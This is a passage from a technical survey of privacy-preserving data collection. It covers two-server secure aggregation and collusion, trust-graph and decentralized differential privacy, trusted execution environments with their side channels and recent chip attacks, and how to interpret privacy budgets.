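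Few protocols provably protect against a malicious server and malicious clients at once. Ma and colleagues point out that some earlier protocols are claimed to be private against a malicious server, but the versions that also check clients' inputs have no security proof. Armadillo assumes a semi-honest server.

### What a dishonest server can still learn

Even a perfect protocol reveals the sum, and a dishonest server may be able to choose whose data goes into it. Geoghegan and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind on DAP. The server that receives the reports, called the leader, could fill a batch with false reports whose values it knows and subtract them from the result. In one mode of the protocol, it could also select a batch containing only one person's reports. In federated learning, the server also sends out the model that phones train, and may be able to craft it so that one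 person's data dominates the sum.

These attacks change the meaning of c in the noise calculation. A server that can create fake phones doesn't need real phone owners to collude, so 99 percent collusion becomes plausible even though that many owners are unlikely to conspire against one person. If all the other phones in a round are fake, the target is protected only by the noise from their own phone. In a system of 10,000 phones that is designed to tolerate 50 percent collusion, that noise has one five-thousandth of the required variance. The assumption that most phones are honest therefore depends on someone other than the server checking that they are real.

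The same problem arises when the server chooses a committee. DisAgg picks its committee at random and makes it large enough that the chance of too many colluders is about one in a trillion. A malicious server could ignore the random draw and appoint colluders. Mehmood and colleagues therefore recommend a public source of randomness that the server can't control.

Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating clients and limiting how many reports each can send, though they don't require authentication, since many apps have no user accounts. Both servers also enforce a minimum batch size. Noise from the honest server is more dependable because it protects every person even if all the other reports in the batch are fake.

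### Who runs the second server

A company that wants two servers has to find someone independent to run the second. Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, call this the hardest barrier to deployment. They work for the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs the web-security service Let's Encrypt. ISRG's Divvi Up service runs one of the two servers for other organizations.

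The browser Firefox uses Divvi Up to collect metrics privately. Pitman (2023), in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, explains that each browser sends one share to a Divvi Up server and the other to a server run by Mozilla, Firefox's developer. Each server adds up its shares, and Mozilla combines the two totals. By July 2026, Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years of operation, with peaks above 450 million a week. Geoghegan and Jones (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, estimate that running the second server costs about $2,000 a month at 100 million reports a week, or less than half a cent per thousand reports.

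According to Fu and Wang, Apple has used Prio with differential privacy since iOS 17 to collect information about photos, such as tags and locations, for its Memories and Places features. They don't say who operates the servers.

Google uses a different approach for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports features such as warnings about unwanted content. Gascón and Raykova describe a system with one-message secure aggregation, in which small committees of phones help decrypt the noisy total. The server's part runs inside trusted hardware as a second layer of protection. Ma and colleagues report that federated learning has also consistently used a single server. They argue that a company can rarely properly isolate its own servers from one another, and that outside servers add engineering work and operational risk.

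Jones and Geoghegan argue that the two operators can be trusted because they have separate infrastructure, independent incentives and separate oversight. Neither Jones and Geoghegan's account nor Pitman's cites a contract term, a law or an audit that prevents the operators from sharing data. The technical standard by Barnes and colleagues leaves enforcement of non-collusion to each application.

Steinke suggests several ways to give the assumption more support:

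- A trusted organization could run a server under a contract that forbids it to share data.
- Servers in different countries would fall under different privacy laws, and a lawful request for the raw data would presumably have to satisfy all of them.
- Rival companies could each run a server and rely on their rivalry to keep them from cooperating against users.
- Separate data centres would stop a single dishonest employee or intruder, as long as nobody has access to all of them.

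Each of these can fail. Steinke notes that all the servers may use the same software or hardware supplier, and that an organization's leadership could override any separation between its own servers. A contract also makes one operator the other's customer, and the hired operator may be reluctant to challenge its customer. Outside funding can raise similar questions. Divvi Up's funders include Meta, according to ISRG's *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta*. This funding is not evidence of collusion with Mozilla, but it would matter more if Meta ran the other server.

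### Why outsiders cannot detect collusion

Two servers can follow the protocol and still secretly exchange their shares, and neither users nor researchers can detect it. Jones and Geoghegan write that Firefox users have "publicly verifiable guarantees" of privacy. Outsiders can check that the browser splits its data correctly and can read ISRG's public server code, but neither shows what the operators do with the shares. If the operators collude and the phones added no noise of their own, they can recover every raw value.

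One way to deter collusion is to reward servers that expose it, as *More is Merrier* (2022) proposes. In a simple example, k servers could pool their shares to uncover a secret bit. Whichever reports the bit first gains 2, and the others lose 4. If two servers collude and each is equally likely to report first, each loses 1 on average, so neither has a reason to take part. The calculation can fail if the bit is easy to guess, and proof of collusion is hard to define when users and servers may both lie.

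*A Note Comparing Three Incentive Designs Against Privacy-Targeted Collusion* (Gong, 2025) compares three later schemes of this kind. All three collect evidence from whistleblowers and use payments to deter collusion, but only two provide a general way to produce the evidence. Payments also deter only parties motivated by money, so they offer little protection against a court that orders both operators to hand over their shares or an intruder who breaks into both servers.

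Operators can limit the damage by deleting data early. Under DAP, a server needs to keep only a running total for each batch and a list of the reports it has already counted, so it can delete each share after adding it to the total. Servers that have done this can't reconstruct old reports even if they later decide to collude or receive a court order. Users have to trust that at least one of the two servers deletes its shares.

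## Users who trust some of the others

Two independent servers can produce accurate counts, but a company may struggle to find someone to run the second one. It could instead rely on existing trust among users. Many people share their location with family or close friends but would not want strangers to see it. In *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs*, Ghazi and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a system can gain over the local model by using such relationships.

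### Privacy from everyone outside the neighbourhood

A trust graph has a vertex for each user and an edge between any two users who are willing to share their data with each other. A user's neighbourhood is that user and everyone they share an edge with. A protocol satisfies trust graph differential privacy if, for every user, the combined view of everyone outside the neighbourhood is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to that user's data. As in the local model, the guarantee holds even if all the outsiders collude. Neighbours may see the user's raw data, and the guarantee depends on them not passing it on.

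Trust does not extend from friends to friends of friends. In a blog post about this work, Manurangsi and Wang (2025) give an example in which Alice shares her location with Bob, Bob shares his with Carol and Dave, and Carol and Dave share theirs with Eve. Bob may know where Alice is, but Carol, Dave and Eve must learn almost nothing about her location, even if they pool their data and everything others have shared with them.

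The central and local models are the two extremes. A star graph, in which everyone trusts one central party, gives the central model. If the graph has no edges, each neighbourhood contains only one user, so the guarantee must hold against everyone else together, as in the local model.

### Sending data to a trusted hub

Suppose each user holds a whole number from 0 to Δ and the company wants the sum. For a yes-or-no count, Δ is 1. The simplest protocol uses a dominating set T, a group of users such that everyone outside the group has a neighbour in it.

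1. Each user outside T sends their number to a neighbour in T.
2. Each member of T adds up these numbers and their own, adds Laplace noise of width Δ/ε, and publishes the result.
3. The company adds up the published results.

Each person's number affects only one published result, which contains enough noise to hide it. The |T| members draw their noise independently, so the squared error is 2Δ²|T|/ε².

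For example, suppose the keyboard company surveys 90 people at ε = 1. Three of them are hubs, and each of the other 87 trusts one hub, with 29 people per hub. Each hub publishes a noisy total for its group of 30. The overall count has a squared error of 6, or a standard deviation of 2.4. The standard deviation would be 1.4 with a trusted server and 9.1 with randomized response.

### Sharing out the noise

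Finding the smallest dominating set is computationally hard in large graphs, and each hub sees raw data. Ghazi and colleagues avoid both problems by letting every user add a fraction of the noise. Call the Laplace noise that a trusted server would add one unit, measured by its variance. A linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently, finds the smallest total amount of noise such that every neighbourhood contains at least one unit. The protocol then works as follows:

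1. Each user splits their number into random shares, as in the two-server system, keeps one and sends one to each neighbour.
2. Each user adds up the shares they hold, adds their own fraction of the noise, and publishes the result.
3. The company adds up all the published results.

Outsiders can learn about a user's number only by combining the results from the whole neighbourhood, and together these results contain at least one unit of noise.

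Suppose 16 people are arranged in a four-by-four grid, and each trusts the six others in the same row or column. The smallest dominating set has four people, so the hub protocol uses four units of noise. If everyone adds a seventh of a unit instead, each neighbourhood of seven people has one unit, and the total is 16/7, or about 2.3 units.

### Why the graph limits accuracy

Ghazi and colleagues also proved a lower bound that depends on the graph's packing number, which is the largest number of users such that no two of their neighbourhoods overlap. In the example with three hubs, the packing number is 3, because one can choose an ordinary user from each group.

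The proof turns any trust graph protocol into a local one. It takes a largest such selection of users and divides the whole graph into groups that each contain one selected user and all their neighbours. A different person then simulates each group, using their own number for the selected user and zero for everyone else. These people don't need to trust one another, so the result is a local protocol with one participant per group and the same error. Chan and colleagues' lower bound for the local model therefore applies, and the squared error must be at least of the order of Δ² times the packing number.

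This bound can be far below what the known protocols achieve. In the grid, any two neighbourhoods overlap, so the packing number is 1. Ghazi and colleagues proved that, with n users, the linear program's total is at most √n times the packing number. Nobody has closed this gap in general.

### Results on nine networks

Ghazi and colleagues solved the linear program for nine networks of emails, social links and ratings to see how much trust might help in practice. The ratio in the table compares the protocol's squared error with that of a local protocol in which every user adds Laplace noise. The last column gives the size of a packing they found, which indicates how much room for improvement remains.

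| Network | Users | Units of noise | Ratio to local error | Packing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,039 | 10 | 0.002 | 10 |
| Twitter | 81,306 | 961 | 0.012 | 843 |
| EU emails (all) | 265,214 | 18,074 | 0.068 | 18,007 |
| Enron emails | 36,692 | 3,061 | 0.083 | 2,784 |
| EU emails (core) | 1,005 | 112 | 0.111 | 103 |
| GitHub | 37,700 | 4,538 | 0.120 | 3,910 |
| Bitcoin Alpha | 3,783 | 686 | 0.181 | 480 |
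| Bitcoin OTC | 5,881 | 1,126 | 0.191 | 691 |
| Epinions | 75,879 | 15,734 | 0.207 | 13,832 |

The linear program needed less noise than the smallest dominating set only on the three email networks, and there by at most about 13 percent. Its main advantages in practice are that it is easy to compute and that no single neighbour receives anyone's raw number.

These ratios overstate the gain for a yes-or-no count, because randomized response has about half the squared error of local Laplace noise. On the network of Epinions, a consumer review site, the trust graph protocol would have a standard deviation of about 177 at ε = 1, compared with 264 for randomized response. Trust between acquaintances would therefore remove about a third of the error on this network. Two servers run by separate institutions would reduce the standard deviation to 2.0, provided users can trust at least one institution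 not to collude with the other.

The very low Facebook ratio also reflects how researchers collected the data. *Discovering Social Circles in Ego Networks* (2012) describes a survey of ten Facebook users that produced a network of 4,039 people. According to SNAP's *Social circles*, Stanford's page for the dataset, the combined graph includes the participants and links each of them to all their friends, so the ten participants are a dominating set by design. A random sample of Facebook users would probably not have one so small. The Twitter data come from 1,000 networks of the same kind, a number close to the 961 units of noise in the table. Without these two datasets, the ratios range from 0.068 to 0.207.

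All these figures were calculated from existing graphs, without a trial involving users. The error formula is a theorem, so the uncertainty is whether the edges represent trust. In the Enron graph, a single email between two people creates an edge. A Twitter follow or a positive rating on either Bitcoin trading platform creates an edge in both directions, and the analysis ignores negative ratings. Someone may email a colleague every day without wanting that colleague to see what they type. Real trust graphs probably have fewer edges, and removing edges can only increase the noise required.

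Permissions that people have given would be better evidence of trust. Ghazi and colleagues suggest using location sharing, where users already choose who can see them, and records of which online services a person allows to exchange their data. Even then, someone must know the whole graph to solve the linear program, and a list of who trusts whom is itself sensitive. Popular users must also send many shares under the protocol. The best-connected GitHub developer would have to send 9,458 for a single sum.

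The method also works for model training, where each user sends an update instead of a number. The hubs can add normally distributed noise to their totals, and the squared error again grows in proportion to the number of hubs.

### When a neighbour turns out to be untrustworthy

If a hub in the simple protocol leaks its data, it exposes the raw answers of everyone who relied on it. If the hub colludes with outsiders, even secret shares give no protection to a user whose only neighbour is the hub, because the hub added all the noise and can subtract it.

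Ghazi and colleagues' robust version protects each user as long as at most t of their neighbours are compromised, without anyone knowing which ones. The protocol stays the same, but the linear program has a stricter condition. Each neighbourhood must still contain one unit of noise after the removal of any t neighbours. The survey of 90 people shows how much the result depends on having several people to trust. In the cases with three trusted hubs, the hubs also trust one another:

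| Whom each ordinary user trusts | Compromised neighbours tolerated | Units of noise | Standard deviation at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |
| One hub | 1 | 87 | 13.2 |
| All three hubs | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| All three hubs | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| All three hubs | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

If users trust only one hub and that hub may be compromised, they can't rely on anyone else's noise, so each of the 87 ordinary users must add a full unit. With three hubs, each hub can add half a unit, and any two still provide enough noise if the third is compromised. The last row is equivalent to Steinke's system with three servers, at least one of which is honest.

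Ghazi and colleagues tested the robust version on the four networks with fewer than 10,000 users. They let a given fraction of each user's neighbours be untrustworthy and rounded the number up, so at any fraction above zero, a user with only one neighbour had no trusted neighbours. For most of these networks, the ratio to the local Laplace error stayed below 0.6 even when half of the neighbours were untrustworthy.

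A ratio of 0.6 means a typical error is about 23 percent smaller than with local Laplace noise. For yes-or-no counts, however, randomized response does better than the robust protocol whenever the ratio is above about 0.5, and it requires no trust. The robust protocol is therefore more promising for sums of larger numbers, or for users who have good reason to trust most of their neighbours.

### Limiting what each user sees

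Trust graphs describe who may see a user's data, while *Privacy Amplification by Decentralization* (Cyffers and Bellet, 2020) starts from what each user can observe in a system without a central server. Users in such a system send messages directly to one another, and each sees only the messages they send or receive. An algorithm satisfies network differential privacy if, for every pair of users, what one of them sees is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to the other's data.

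An edge in this model is a communication channel and does not imply trust, so users need protection from their neighbours too. The definition assumes that nobody can read all the messages and that users do not pool what they see. Cyffers and Bellet also define a version that allows up to c users to collude. Both versions assume that everyone follows the protocol.

The simplest algorithm passes a running total around a ring. Each user adds their number and sends the total on, and only about one user per lap adds noise. The noise already in the total hides everyone else's number. Local privacy would require noise from all n users, so the ring reduces the typical error by a factor of about √n, or 100 for 10,000 users. This matches the accuracy of a trusted server.

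Two colluding users can defeat this algorithm. If the fourth user passes on a total of 212 and the sixth receives 215, together they know the fifth contributed 3. Spreading the noise over all users helps somewhat, but a user between two colluders is still protected only by their own small share of the noise.

Sending the total to a randomly chosen user at each step is safer, because every user adds noise and the attackers don't know which users received the total between the times they saw it. In a system of n users, a group of c colluders acts like one user who receives the total c times as often, so the remaining users have about the same protection as in a system of n/c users. With 10,000 users, 10 colluders reduce the protection to that of a 1,000-user system, and 500 colluders, or 5 percent, reduce it to that of a 20-user system. At about 20 users, Cyffers and Bellet's proven bound for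 sums stops improving on the local model. Secure aggregation can tolerate collusion by half the users with only twice the noise variance.

The random path also worked for training a model. Cyffers and Bellet split a housing dataset among 2,000 simulated users with eight records each. At both ε = 10 and ε = 1, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained with a trusted server, while training under local privacy failed to converge at ε = 1. Their main analysis assumes that users don't know who sent them the model or who receives it next. They show how to drop this assumption, but the full benefit then requires a number of steps proportional to n², which is seldom practical.

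### Less privacy from neighbours than from strangers

In a sparse network, a person's neighbours see messages that contain much of that person's data, while distant users see only mixtures of many people's data. *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the single ε with a separate privacy loss for every pair of users. In its algorithm, each user adds noise to their number once and then repeatedly averages the result with their neighbours' values. The average loss towards a given observer is n/T times smaller than in the local model, where n is the number of users and T is the number of message exchanges the observer takes part in. With 10,000 users and 100 exchanges, it is 100 times smaller.

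This average is not a guarantee for any one person, and a close neighbour may learn as much as the local noise allows. Cyffers and colleagues argue that this can match what people want, since users of a social network may expect less privacy from close relatives than from strangers. The argument works only if edges in the communication network reflect trust between users. If someone intercepts every message, the noise that each user added still provides a weaker, local guarantee.

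*Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (Li, Su et al., 2025) improves the calculation of these privacy losses. It describes privacy by the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections that an attacker faces when trying to tell two datasets apart. It applies this description to models that travel along random paths and to pairs of users who share secrets that let part of their noise cancel out. In the experiments, the method consistently gave a smaller proven ε for the same noise, so users could add less noise and train better models.

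Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, write everything an attacker sees as a combination of the users' updates and their noise, and compute the privacy loss from that. They tested this on four kinds of network, including the friends of one Facebook user and the servers of the video platform PeerTube. The analysis in *Muffliato* had found no benefit over the local model for users one or two steps apart. The new method gave losses up to ten times smaller at these distances, and at least 100 times smaller for users three or more steps apart. (The measure of loss here grows with the square of the noise reduction, so a loss 100 times smaller allows a tenth of the noise against that observer.)

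Bellet and colleagues also designed a training algorithm, MAFALDA-SGD, that keeps the local model's worst-case assumption. Each user correlates the noise in successive updates so that some of it cancels over time, without sharing any secrets. On a house-price prediction task, the algorithm reduced test error by an average of 31 percent at the same ε, or halved the ε needed for the same error. Earlier decentralized systems therefore lost some of their accuracy under local privacy because they used noise inefficiently, and designers can recover that accuracy without requiring users to trust anyone.

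## Trusted hardware in place of a trusted company

A company can also offer the accuracy of the central model by processing users' data in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a protected part of a server's processor and memory that even the company running the server is not supposed to be able to read. Users then have to trust the chip and the published code instead of the company's promises.

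### What a phone checks before it uploads

The chip keeps the contents of the TEE encrypted in memory and shields them from the server's operating system and from the hypervisor, the software that manages its virtual machines. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running inside:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software, which changes if anyone alters the code. In Google's system, the layers are the firmware, the kernel, the operating system and the container that holds the program.
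2. The chip signs these fingerprints with a secret attestation key.
3. A certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The outsider checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of the software they expect.

A phone can't check every server this way, because some of them will only start work after it has uploaded its data. In Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Google's engineers describe how a key service solves this:

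1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log. The policy lists the programs that may process the data, their privacy parameters, and how often they may use each upload.
2. The phone fetches an encryption key from the key service, which itself runs in TEEs. It checks the service's attestation and confirms that both the service's software and the policy are in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads both.
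4. The key service checks the attestation of any server that asks for the data, and releases the decryption key only if the server's software matches the policy.
5. The program adds noise and releases the result. The key service records the release, so the operator can't repeat the calculation with fresh noise and average the noise away.

The log prevents Google from showing different policies to different phones. Anyone can also build the programs from their published source code and compare the fingerprints. But the phone only checks that a policy is in the log, not that it protects privacy well. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) accept that a policy may be careless or malicious, and rely on users and auditors to notice.

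### What users still have to trust

Google's design assumes that the chip maker and the operator don't collude. Eichner and colleagues argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware works as promised or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. Protocols that use two non-colluding servers make a similar assumption, but here the chip maker doesn't have to run anything.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models too large for a phone, lacks this separation because Apple makes the chips and operates the servers. Apple promises that nobody but the user can access the data, not even Apple. It publishes the software for security research, and its devices send data only to servers that attest to running a publicly listed version, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2024). The security firm Trail of Bits praised parts of the design but noted in *PCC* (2024)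 that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A technical brief from Google describes a similar service, Private AI Compute, that runs on Google's own processors. Both services answer one person's request at a time, so there is no ε to report because there is no total to add noise to.

The published code also has to be correct. Cheu and colleagues give an example in which a program limits how many groups each person can count towards, and sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the uploads. An operator could mix Alice's upload with 82 fake users who belong to one group and 17 who belong to two. The limit would then be 1 or 2, revealing whether Alice belongs to one group or two. Google's program prevents this by computing the percentile with differential privacy.

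Attestation also identifies the software a server runs, but not which server is running it. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that attackers can exploit this to divert a connection, so that a phone verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the problem affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

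### What trusted hardware gains

If the TEE works, the keyboard company's count has a standard deviation of 1.4 at ε = 1, the same as with a trusted server. Fake users can weaken other users' privacy guarantee under secure aggregation, where each phone adds part of the noise, but not here, because the program in the TEE adds all of it.

TEEs also make it practical to run programs that would be very slow under cryptography. Google runs a language model with 4 billion parameters inside a TEE to sort transcripts from its Recorder app by topic, and releases only noisy totals. Without the TEE, the phones would have to run a smaller model themselves.

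The most detailed results are for Gboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, compare Google's new TEE system with its previous federated learning system, whose server-side processing users could not verify:

| | Previous system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time to train an English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |
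| Privacy loss of the English model (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the two English models performed about equally well on measures such as typing speed. Daly and colleagues report that the new privacy budget is three times smaller when measured in zCDP, a variant of differential privacy in which the loss grows roughly with the square of ε. By the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls by less than half, from about 8.3 to 4.7.

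Much of the improvement comes from better scheduling. In the previous system, the server had to use whichever phones were available in each round. The new system collects encrypted training data first, then decides when to use each upload. Over 5,000 rounds of training, this reduced the maximum number of times one device could contribute from eight to three, so protecting each device required less noise. The system has so far trained models with up to 10 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

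### What an operator can learn without decrypting anything

A server's operator can observe how much memory a program uses, when it sends messages and how long they are, even if the contents are encrypted. Such side channels can defeat differential privacy, because the noise it adds protects only the program's output.

Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, found two such leaks in Google's system. Suppose a query counts users by app and operating system, and an attacker submits fake reports only for five apps on Android. In an early version, the encrypted message between two servers was 190 bytes long if the target used Reddit on Android, which was already among the fake reports, but 217 bytes if they used Reddit on iOS. Memory use could reveal the same kind of information, because a table takes up more space once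 it has enough different entries.

Google now adds a random amount of padding to the messages. The relative overhead halves each time the number of groups doubles, so it is small for queries with many groups. Bell-Clark and colleagues also propose randomizing the point at which tables grow. They list four other side channels as open research problems: the timing of messages, which data the program accesses, which instructions it runs, and when its encrypted memory changes.

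Oblivious algorithms address some of these leaks by making a program's memory accesses and instructions independent of the data. This is easy for a single count, because the program updates the same counter for every user. It is much harder for a histogram, where the choice of counter reveals the user's item. The program can hide that choice by accessing every counter for every user, but with 100 million users and 100 million items that takes 10¹⁶ steps.

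Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi (2026), in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model*, avoid this by running an augmented shuffler, which adds dummy values to users' data, inside a TEE. A straightforward version would reveal the number of dummies through its memory use, and an operator could then subtract them from the histogram. Their program works as follows:

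1. It reserves a number of memory slots for each item and fills them with blanks.
2. It replaces some of the blanks with dummies, going through every slot in the same way so that an observer can't tell which ones changed.
3. It shuffles the users' values, dummies and blanks together with an oblivious algorithm.
4. The server outside the TEE discards the blanks and estimates the frequencies.

The number of slots can be fixed or random. Random numbers save time but reveal a little to the server's administrators, so Murakami and colleagues give separate privacy budgets for administrators and for everyone else. They ran the program on Intel SGX, an older type of TEE, and extrapolated from smaller tests to estimate these times for 100 million users and 100 million items:

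| Method | Estimated time | ε for the public | ε for administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram that accesses every counter | 270 days | 1 | – |
| Most accurate shuffler, fixed slots | 16 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Most accurate shuffler, random slots | 8 hours | 0.1 | 1 |
| Faster shuffler, fixed slots | 29 minutes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Faster shuffler, random slots | 13 minutes | 0.1 | 1 |

The faster versions discard about 95 percent of users' values at ε = 0.1, which makes the estimates less accurate. With at most 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the ordinary histogram is about as fast as the shuffler, or faster. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that measure running time, though Murakami and colleagues say a program with a constant running time would prevent them.

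### Attacks on the chips in 2025 and 2026

Obliviousness doesn't help if an attacker can read the protected memory itself. Researchers published at least seven attacks on Intel and AMD server chips between October 2025 and November 2026. The Hacker News (2025) reported on Battering RAM, and Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked. *Confidential Computing*, also from The Hacker News, summarizes the other four from 2026.

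| Attack | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Physical access and a $50 device | Integrity of encrypted memory on older Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and a device costing under $1,000 | Secrecy of keys on Intel and AMD chips, including some attestation keys |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host server | Integrity of programs on AMD chips |
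| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation, on AMD chips |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the host's software, brief physical access and a device costing under $200 | Integrity of memory on Intel and AMD chips, and attestation on Intel TDX |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (startup firmware) | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation, on AMD chips |
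| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy of memory on AMD chips |

Chip makers treat software and physical attacks differently. AMD lists fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated August 12, three months before the attacks became public. Customers also need BIOS updates from their server makers, and AMD planned to supply the firmware for those updates in November (Skyfall) and December (Mior). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because its protection isn't meant to withstand physical attacks.

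Some of the weaknesses come from design choices that made the chips practical for large servers. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain in *DDRop* that the memory encryption hides data but doesn't prove that it is current. An attacker can therefore stop the server from saving new data, and the processor will accept the old data in its place.

Eichner and colleagues also excluded physical attacks, partly because they required "a very high degree of sophistication". Devices costing between $50 and $1,000 weaken this argument. The exclusion matters more here than in ordinary computer security, because the company that users want protection from may own the building where the servers are. A TEE therefore protects users better against a remote intruder or a single curious engineer than against a company determined to read their data.

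### What survives if the chip fails

A forged attestation can do more damage than a leak from one server. An attacker could use it to pass off an unprotected machine as an approved one, and a key service that accepted it would hand over the keys to many users' uploads. The public log wouldn't reveal the forgery, because the forged report would name only approved software. Updating the chips may not prevent forgery either, since TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025).

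Such an attack could expose more data in Google's new Gboard system than in the previous one, because phones now upload their training data instead of model updates. Sending only updates, as Avent and colleagues advised, would lose some of the improvement in accuracy and privacy, because Google's scheduling method requires the training data in advance.

Deleting keys early limits how much an attacker can get. Google's key service erases each decryption key after a set period, such as 30 days, after which nobody can use it to read old uploads. But Cheu and colleagues say outsiders can't verify that the service enforces this limit. Apple instead tries to prevent attackers from targeting particular users. According to 9to5Mac, Apple says even someone with physical access to its servers would have no technical means of doing so.

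Phones can also add noise before uploading. Suppose 100 million phones use randomized response with a local budget of 3.5, and one person in 1,000 typed the new word. The standard deviation of the count would rise from 1.4 to about 1,800, which is less than 2 percent of the 100,000 people who typed it. If the chip failed, an attacker who saw a phone report a 1 could be only about 3 percent sure that its owner had typed the word. With 10,000 phones, the standard deviation would be 18, more than the 10 people who typed the word. Local noise therefore adds protection with little loss of accuracy when counts are large, but it doesn't suit small groups or programs that need to read the original text.

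A second trust anchor can protect the data without this loss of accuracy. Google's SafetyCore system does this by running secure aggregation inside a TEE. Gascón and Raykova explain that individual data never appears unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the TEE, so an attacker who breaks the chip would still need help from the committees of phones. This protection works for sums, but Google's systems for training on raw text and summarizing transcripts still depend on the chip to keep individual data secret.

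## What the privacy guarantee assumes the attacker knows

The servers, shufflers and chips in the earlier sections limit who can see people's raw data. The company still publishes a count or a model, and ε limits what anyone can learn about one person from it. That limit holds even against an attacker who already knows every other person's record. For models, the usual proof also assumes the attacker sees every intermediate version from training. Few attackers know this much, so a model may leak far less than its ε allows. Designers often rely on this difference when they choose an ε of 8 or 10, where the worst-case bound alone guarantees very little.

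### An attacker who knows everyone else's data

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, give the example of a company that asks its employees whether they feel supported by their manager. The manager receives a noisy count of the answers. Suppose that ε is 0.1, and that the manager knows every answer but one and starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that this last employee said no. After seeing the noisy count, the manager's estimate will be between 48 and 52 percent. (If δ is 10⁻⁷ instead of zero, this holds with at least 99 percent probability.)

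A manager of five people might know the answers of all four besides the target. Nobody knows what millions of phone owners typed, but an operator who fills a dataset with fake users knows every record except the target's. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that the informed attacker, who is assumed to know every record but the target's, also covers this kind of poisoning.

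The definition of differential privacy doesn't mention what the attacker knows. Kazan and colleagues prefer to interpret it in terms of an informed attacker because this makes the guarantee easier to explain. They also describe one interpretation that assumes people's records are independent, and another that compares what an attacker concludes with and without the target's data.

### Why difficult guesses get more protection

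How much an attacker can learn also depends on how hard the secret is to guess. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, consider an attacker whose guess would be right with probability p without the published result. With it, the guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

The formula follows from the odds. Before the release, the odds of a correct guess are p to 1 − p. The release can multiply them by at most e^ε, and turning the new odds back into a probability gives the formula. At ε = 1 and p = 1/2, the result is 0.73, the same limit as for one person's bit in the local model. The table gives the highest possible success rate in other cases, with δ = 0:

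| Chance of a correct guess beforehand | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 95% | 99.97% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 17% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 23% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

At ε = 10, the bound gives no useful protection against membership inference, where the attacker tries to find out whether a person's record is in the data. But an attacker trying to guess a six-digit code would fail at least 97 percent of the time.

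The bound also covers approximate guesses and attacks on many people at once. A low risk per person can still add up. If an attacker makes a one-in-a-million guess about each of a million people at ε = 10, the bound allows about 22,000 correct guesses on average.

Swanberg and colleagues used the bound to find what ε would protect three kinds of secret in a language model's training data. They required that, even for the easiest secret of each kind, the release raise the attacker's probability of success by no more than 5 percent of the gap between its initial value and certainty.

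| Secret | Largest ε that meets the requirement |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an Enron email, given the surrounding text | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a user | 0.25 |

Many people choose passwords such as 123456789. By the formula, an ε of 0.25 corresponds to an attacker having about an 18 percent chance of guessing the most common password without seeing the model. At ε = 10, the bound allows the attacker to become almost certain of such a password, while a random number stays safe. Tests that plant only random numbers in the training data therefore greatly underestimate the risk to people with common secrets.

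They also compared the bound with a real attack on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it on 100 planted secrets, each chosen from ten possible tokens, and had the attacker combine the finished model's predictions with the known frequencies of the tokens. This attack did nearly as well as the best possible attack on an idealized version of the noise at ε = 1 and ε = 100, but much worse at ε = 10. One likely reason is that the attacker saw only the final model and missed secrets that the model had learned early in training and later forgotten.

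### Better accounting against the same attacker

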